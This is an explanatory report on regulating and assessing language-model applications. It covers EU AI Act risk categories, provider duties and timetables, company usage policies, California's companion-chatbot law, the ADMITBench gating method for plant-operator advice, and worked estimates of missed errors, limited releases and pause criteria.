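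Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A useful log for a language model would include the versions of the model and system prompt, the input and output, each guardrail's result, and the final human decision. Without the version numbers, an investigator could not tell which system produced a disputed output.

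Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It also requires providers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A recruiter who receives only a score may lack a good basis for rejecting it, even with the authority to do so.

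### One model in four jobs

The table applies these rules to four uses of the same model.

| Use | Category | Reason | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting marketing text | Transparency duties only | Not in Annex III | Marking of generated text |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Evaluates people for employment | Risk management, logs, human oversight, notice to applicants |
| Answering bank customers | Transparency duties only | Takes no part in credit decisions | Notice that the customer is talking to an AI system |
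| Assessing personal loan applications | High-risk | Evaluates creditworthiness | The same duties as for ranking applicants, and an assessment by the bank of the effects on fundamental rights |

A company that drafts marketing text with a language model needs no risk management system, logs or human overseer under the Act. The tool's provider must mark the text as AI-generated, unless the tool only helps with standard editing. If the provider also offers the tool for writing job descriptions, the European Commission would exempt that use from the high-risk requirements if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but not if the model chooses the qualifications, because they can influence who gets the job.

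One clear case is the Commission's example of a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a list such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can override the list, but it is still the main input to their decision, and the tool could push women or disabled people down the ranking. To test for this, the provider could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The log should record which version of the tool produced each ranking and whether the recruiter changed it. The person overseeing the system should also read a sample of low-ranked applications, because a recruiter who reads only the top five won't notice when a better candidate is ranked lower.

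The Act imposes few requirements on the bank's assistant, even when it helps with a loan form. The Commission places it outside the credit category as long as it takes no part in the assessment, so it can explain terms and even tell customers how particular answers might affect their chances of approval. If the assistant passed its own evaluation of a customer to the loan software, the two would probably count as one high-risk system.

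A small feature can also change the assistant's category. If the bank adds software that infers anger from callers' voices, that software is an emotion recognition system, which is normally high-risk. Using it on the bank's own call-centre employees would be illegal, except for medical or safety reasons. But a classifier that identifies distressed customers only from the words they type would not change the assistant's category, because it does not use biometric data.

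For loans, the high-risk category covers assessments of people but not companies. The Commission also leaves out systems used only for fraud detection, pricing, or loans it regards as non-essential, such as travel loans. A system that assesses both mortgages and travel loans is high-risk. Risk management for such a system should include checking whether comparable applicants get different results. The loan officer needs the facts behind each recommendation, and the bank needs logs that preserve them, because a rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

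### When the customer becomes the provider

A recruitment agency might take a general chat assistant, write a system prompt telling it to rank applicants, and sell the result under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 25* places the provider's duties on a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way, so that it becomes high-risk. The assistant's original developer is then no longer the provider of that particular system. A bank that adapts a general assistant to assess its own borrowers can also take on the provider's duties, even if it never sells the result.

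The new provider may know little about how the model was trained or where it tends to fail, so the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The Omnibus specified these duties and made breaches punishable by fines.

The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The agency would then have a provider's obligations but no right to this help. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, but a supplier that has forbidden such use has little reason to sign one.

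Responsibility can also fall on the original developer. If it presents its assistant as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose, making it high-risk from the start. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed a recruiter using the assistant to sort CVs. Whether the agency or the developer is the provider may therefore depend on how the developer marketed the assistant. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be harder to identify.

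### The timetable and the draft guidelines

The Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Act's main dates are now as follows.

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material; marking by content generators already on the market before August |
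| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under product safety law |

The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were originally due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

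Older systems get more time. If a provider lawfully releases an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An unchanged product could stay exempt for years, although replacing the language model inside it might well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

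The Commission's classification guidelines are also late. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, so the draft's examples could still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

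### The model companies' own rules

Companies that sell access to models also sort applications by use. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 has extra requirements for high-risk uses in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance and employment. A qualified professional must review the model's advice or decision before it becomes final, and the business must disclose its use of AI. Anthropic limits these requirements to output that reaches consumers. It is unclear how that limit applies to a ranking of job applicants that only recruiters see.

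OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review.

Human review has a different effect under these policies than under the Act. If a loan officer reviews every recommendation, the bank meets OpenAI's condition, but its system is still high-risk under EU law. The policies also cover some uses that Annex III omits, such as a chatbot that gives consumers legal advice.

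A company can apply its policy worldwide and change it much faster than a legislature can change a law. Its main sanction is cutting off the customer's access, which does little for a job applicant whom the system has already rejected. The policy also gives the applicant no right to an explanation.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, covers only companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. This definition depends on what the chatbot can do, whereas classification under the EU Act starts from the provider's stated purpose. The California law could therefore cover an assistant advertised for homework if users can form a relationship with it.

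The operator may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish the protocol's details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

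Unlike the EU's transparency duties, SB 243 requires a particular safeguard, but it sets no minimum recall. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A report of 10,000 referrals could come from a check that found 10,000 of 10,500 people in crisis, or from one that found 10,000 of 100,000. Regulators would need an estimate of the missed cases to distinguish the two.

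### Risks that the categories miss

Suppose a customer who has fallen behind on a loan writes to the bank's assistant about suicide. The EU Act imposes only transparency duties for this assistant, and SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for customer service. Neither law specifically requires the bank to give the customer a crisis number or pass the conversation to a person, although failing to do so could lead to a claim under other laws.

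The EU Act has a similar gap for general chatbots. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, does not mention companionship or emotional support, so the conversations behind the lawsuits over ChatGPT could have fallen outside it. The ban on harmful manipulation might still cover an extreme design. A chatbot might be high-risk because its maker also promotes it for hiring, but that would not necessarily help a suicidal user. When discussing credit scores, the European Commission limits the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose. If the same approach applied here, the maker would have to examine how the chatbot ranks applicants but not how it responds to somebody in crisis.

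The list can also impose heavy duties where little is at stake. A café that uses a model to rank five applicants for a summer job has a system in the same category as an agency that screens half a million people. But some uses that look minor can do serious harm. The Commission classifies a website that ranks self-employed people for household tasks as high-risk. A worker whom the site always lists last could lose their livelihood, even though a bad ranking does little harm to a customer who wants a shelf put up.

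Some boundaries are hard to justify by the harm involved. Software that sets the price of health insurance is high-risk, but the Commission's draft leaves out software that decides whether to pay a claim. Wrongly refusing to pay for an operation could do more immediate harm than charging a slightly higher premium.

### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list lets a developer find an application's category before writing any code, and the category is the same in every EU country. If the category depended on each company's estimate of harm, two companies with identical products could choose different categories, and both would have a financial reason to estimate low. The list also exempts most applications from the high-risk duties.

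The Act also makes responsibility clearer, because some company has to hold the documentation for every high-risk system and answer to the authorities before anybody is harmed. An injured person who has to prove fault afterwards may first need to find out which company wrote the system prompt, chose the model or switched off a filter. Responsibility under Article 25 is least clear for general assistants, because who counts as the provider can depend on vague marketing.

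The Commission must review the list every year and can, without a new law, add uses that meet the Act's conditions. Companies cannot always predict how the Act will classify a product. The draft guidelines on Annex III alone run to nearly 150 pages, and a company could still reasonably be unsure whether its product ranks people or only sorts their files.

A list works well for hiring and credit, where the purpose already identifies who could be harmed and how. It works less well for open conversation, where the danger may come from something the user mentions in the thirtieth message. A rule based on what the chatbot can do, like California's, suits that risk better. (The next section explains how to assess a single application.)

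## Advice to industrial operators: assessing one application before release

Applications in the same legal category can differ greatly in how often they fail and how much harm each failure does, so a developer has to assess each one separately. Advice to chemical plant operators is a useful case because bad advice can injure people, and because the plant already has procedures and simulations to check the advice against.

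*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, proposes a method for judging whether a model's advice to plant operators is admissible. It includes working software and profiles of two plants. It reports no results for any language model, so it offers a design for an assessment but no evidence about how models perform.

Language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries. Misra and colleagues do not suggest that a model should replace a plant's safety systems.

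### From a diagnosis to an action

Suppose the flow of coolant drops in a reactor that needs constant cooling. A model may diagnose the loss of cooling correctly and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a faulty flow meter, exceeds the model's authority or comes too late. A model that cannot identify the cause may still be right to recommend pausing the process and calling a supervisor. Misra and colleagues therefore judge the action separately from the diagnosis.

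The software turns each answer into an action record, which contains the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence cited, the checks already made, the model's authority and how to reverse the action. The software then compares this record with a plant profile written by engineers. The profile describes the equipment, the procedures and the safety case, which sets out the plant's hazards and the conditions that keep them under control. The profile can also include a simulation of what the action would do. Each test scenario supplies the current readings and alarms, and marks any sensors the model should not rely on.

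A model can have one of three levels of authority. An advisory model can explain and recommend checks, but cannot issue instructions that directly change the plant. A supervised model can propose limited corrections for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous model can propose actions from a fixed list within set operating limits. The operator can reduce a model's authority during an incident, for example when sensors fail, but the model cannot increase it by stating that the situation requires more.

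### Five gates

Each record has to pass five gates. The examples of failure are illustrative.

| Gate | What it tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0: record integrity | The record is complete and fits the plant's safety case | It names a valve that the plant does not have |
| T1: evidence and state | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant | It relies on a flow meter marked as faulty |
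| T2: hazard | The model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or passes the decision to a person | It overlooks the danger of a runaway reaction |
| T3: admissibility | The action respects authority, procedure and the rules on reversibility and escalation | An advisory model orders a change to a valve |
| T4: consequences | The plant stays within safe limits for a set period | The simulated temperature is safe for five minutes but too high after twenty |

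The plant profile or the evaluation software sets the period for T4, so a model cannot set a shorter one that hides a delayed effect. The software evaluates these gates using fixed rules, without a language model, so the same record and settings always produce the same result.

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score and stays out of the ranking. Step T5 ranks the remaining actions by usefulness, and T6 keeps the evidence an auditor would need. Unlike the refund checker LEANGUARD, ADMITBench evaluates proposed actions offline, and a pass does not authorise anyone to carry them out.

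### Why gates differ from averages

For a record that passes every gate, the overall score is

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅,

where s₁ to s₄ measure quality on T1 to T4, s₅ measures usefulness, and each runs from 0 to 1. Without the gates, an action that scored zero on hazard and full marks on everything else would still get 85 out of 100.

The next table uses invented scores for two responses to the cooling problem.

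| | Reduce the feed and keep running | Stop the feed and call a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 100 | 95 |
| Hazard | 67 | 90 |
| Admissibility | 100 | 90 |
| Consequences | 100 | 95 |
| Usefulness | 100 | 70 |
| Weighted average | 95 | 88 |
| Hazard gate | Fail | Pass |
| Verdict | Rejected | Admitted |

Reducing the feed passes two of three equally weighted hazard checks, but the model's answer doesn't account for a possible runaway reaction. ADMITBench would reject it without calculating its score of 95. Stopping the feed passes every gate, although it is less useful because it reduces production.

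An average makes sense when a strength can make up for a weakness, as when a slower repair is also cheaper. But citing good evidence does not make up for overlooking an explosion hazard. Each gate can also reject sound advice. If each of the five gates wrongly rejected 2% of sound actions, independently of the others, together they would reject nearly 10%.

The gates apply to single actions, so average scores can mislead when comparing whole models. Suppose 60 of one model's 100 proposed actions pass, with an average score of 95, while all 100 of another's pass, with an average of 88. The first model has the higher average only because its 40 rejected actions have no score. Misra and colleagues recommend reporting how many actions fail at each gate. They do not say how many failures should disqualify a model, so the plant has to set that limit.

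### What remains a proposal

The two plant profiles cover a cooled reactor and a distillation column. One of the column's cases tests whether a model without the necessary authority passes the decision to a person instead of acting. The same team wrote both profiles. All the test cases are public, so a developer could tune a model to them. Misra and colleagues plan to test several models, add hidden cases and compare models with human operators and simple rules.

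They also plan to try the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with many interacting parts. If this requires changes to the shared evaluation software, they will count that as evidence against their claim that the method carries over to new plants. An engineer's mistake in a profile would produce wrong verdicts, as a mistake in coded refund rules does. The gates do not measure how a tired operator would respond to the advice.

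### What makes one application riskier than another

Most applications have no plant profile to test against, but a developer can still compare their risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the American standards institute, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. It suggests sorting systems into risk tiers by factors such as harm to public safety, psychological effects, unequal effects on different groups, and performance that varies over time, but it gives no weights or formula.

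The table applies seven factors to two rules. One requires a shop's assistant to keep a formal tone, and the other requires a health service's assistant to give only correct medication doses.

| Factor | Tone rule | Medication dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | An annoyed customer | Possible injury or death |
| Reversibility | The shop can apologise | The patient may already have taken the drug |
| Number of replies | 1,000,000 a month | 1,000,000 a month |
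| Length of conversations | Formality may slip in later replies | The model may ignore an allergy mentioned 30 turns earlier |
| Vulnerability of users | Mostly low | Often high, since many are ill |
| Ease of checking | A classifier can judge tone, with some errors | Software can enforce a maximum dose, but the right dose depends on the patient |
| Human review in time | Rarely needed | A pharmacist can check before dispensing |

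The number of replies, the length of conversations and the ease of checking mainly affect how many violations get through. The other factors mainly affect how much harm each violation does. Reversibility and ease of checking matter here, although NIST's list of tiering factors does not include them.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can act before the harm occurs. A plant operator may have only minutes to do so, compared with the hour a pharmacist may have. CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it, and that people who rely on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed.

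NIST's later publications do not supply the missing numbers. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note from April (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), outlines a guide for critical infrastructure. The guide is meant to cover needs such as predictable behaviour and safe failure, but the note sets no limits on error rates. NIST is also revising the main framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

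### Estimating the violations that remain

Suppose an application sends N replies a month, a share v of them break a rule, and a check has recall r. The number of violations that get past the check is

N × v × (1 − r).

With 1,000,000 replies, a violation rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, the check catches 900 of the 1,000 violations and misses 100.

For the tone rule, that means 100 overly casual replies a month. The shop could reasonably accept this, since a stricter check would delay a million replies and prevent very little harm.

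For the medication rule, the automatic check misses 100 wrong doses a month. Suppose a pharmacist catches 80% of these, and one in ten of the rest would seriously harm a patient. That leaves 20 wrong doses and two serious injuries a month, or 24 injuries a year. To reduce injuries to one a year by improving only the automatic check, the developer would have to raise its recall from 90% to about 99.6%. It would probably be easier to have the application look up the dose in an approved table and use the model only to explain it.

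### The objection about false precision

The figure of "two serious injuries a month" is four guesses multiplied by a known number of replies, so it is less certain than it may sound. The next table gives a plausible range for each guess and shows how the result changes when only that guess changes.

| Assumption | Estimate | Range | Serious injuries a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a wrong dose | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.3% | 0.6 to 6 |
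| Wrong doses the check misses | 10% | 5% to 20% | 1 to 4 |
| Remaining wrong doses the pharmacist misses | 20% | 10% to 50% | 1 to 5 |
| Wrong doses that would cause serious injury | 10% | 1% to 30% | 0.2 to 6 |

The result ranges from 0.015 injuries a month (about one every five and a half years) if every assumption is at its favourable end to 90 a month (three a day) if every assumption is at its unfavourable end. A developer who puts the single figure of two in a safety document should give this range beside it.

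The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption matters most. The share of wrong doses that would cause serious injury changes the result by a factor of 30, while the recall of the check, which developers usually spend more time on, changes it by a factor of 4. Pharmacists could narrow the range for that share by grading a few hundred wrong doses before anybody improves the check.

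The ranges also show whether more measurement is needed before release. In the worst case for the tone rule, 600 casual replies get through each month, which is still acceptable, so the shop can release its assistant without knowing the exact rate. The range for the medication rule runs from arguably tolerable to catastrophic, so the health service needs better measurements before a full release.

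### Measuring the unknowns in a limited release

A developer usually knows only one number in the estimate, the expected number of replies. Laboratory tests are a poor source for the others. NIST warns that tests before release may not match the conditions of use, and suggests field tests with large groups of users to estimate how likely a risk is in practice. A limited release can serve the same purpose if people check every reply before it takes effect.

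Suppose pharmacists check 10,000 replies and find 10 wrong doses. The measured rate is 0.1%, but chance alone means the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the automatic check caught 9 of the 10, its recall could be from 56% to more than 99%. To measure recall better, the developer can plant known errors. If the check catches 180 of 200, its recall on errors of that kind is probably between 85% and 93%, though real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

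The developer should measure how often the pharmacists catch errors that the check missed, because the pharmacists and the check may miss the same cases, as Yang's pairs of judges did.

Utah's pilot with the health technology company Doctronic is a limited release for medication. It covers routine renewals that follow medical guidelines, so the AI does not choose a new treatment. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then 10% of later cases. The difference matters because 250 patients in total may include very few who take any particular drug.

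Both samples are small for detecting rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of finding at least one would be 22% in a sample of 250 cases and 71% in a sample of 1,250.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so in about 6.5% of all cases the AI would have renewed a prescription against the reviewing physician's judgement. Those renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

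Disputes over whether to halt an AI application are easier to settle if everyone involved has agreed in advance on what would stop its release. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot halted. By October, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, the state's experiment covered pilots by four companies, and two large health systems had signed on.

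### When to pause

NIST advises organisations to set minimum standards for release, criteria for switching a system off and a plan for halting it, but practice is less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly, and another said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. How often to monitor and whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk are still open questions, according to NIST (2026).

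The health service could pause its assistant if any of these happens:

- A wrong dose reaches a patient and causes serious harm, or easily could have.
- In a month when pharmacists check 10,000 replies, they find four or more wrong doses that the automatic check missed.
- Pharmacists can no longer finish their reviews before the medicine leaves the pharmacy.
- The automatic check or the log stops working.

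The limit of four comes from the estimate that, at the expected rates, the check misses one wrong dose in 10,000 replies. If errors are independent, four or more misses would occur by chance in about 2% of months, so false pauses would be rare. If the true rate of missed errors were five times as high, the limit would trigger a pause in the first month about 73% of the time. The first condition does not depend on any rate, for the same reason that ADMITBench uses gates.

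The application should go through full review again whenever the model version, system prompt or patient group changes, because the earlier measurements may no longer apply. The tone rule needs only a monthly sample, and the shop can correct a decline while the assistant keeps running.

At full volume, people can't check every reply, and a small random sample will miss rare errors. To be 95% confident that fewer than one reply in 10,000 contains a missed error, reviewers must read about 30,000 replies that the check passed and find no errors. They can reduce the work by reading a larger share of the replies that scored just below the check's threshold, then weighting the results to represent all replies. For example, if they read one in ten of the borderline replies and one in a thousand of the others, each error they find counts as 10 errors if the reply was borderline and 1,000 if it wasn't.

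Operators also need a working alternative during a pause, since a patient who cannot get a prescription may also be harmed. CISA advises plants to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would then need. The person on duty should have the authority to order the pause, and pharmacists and plant operators should regularly practise working without the model.
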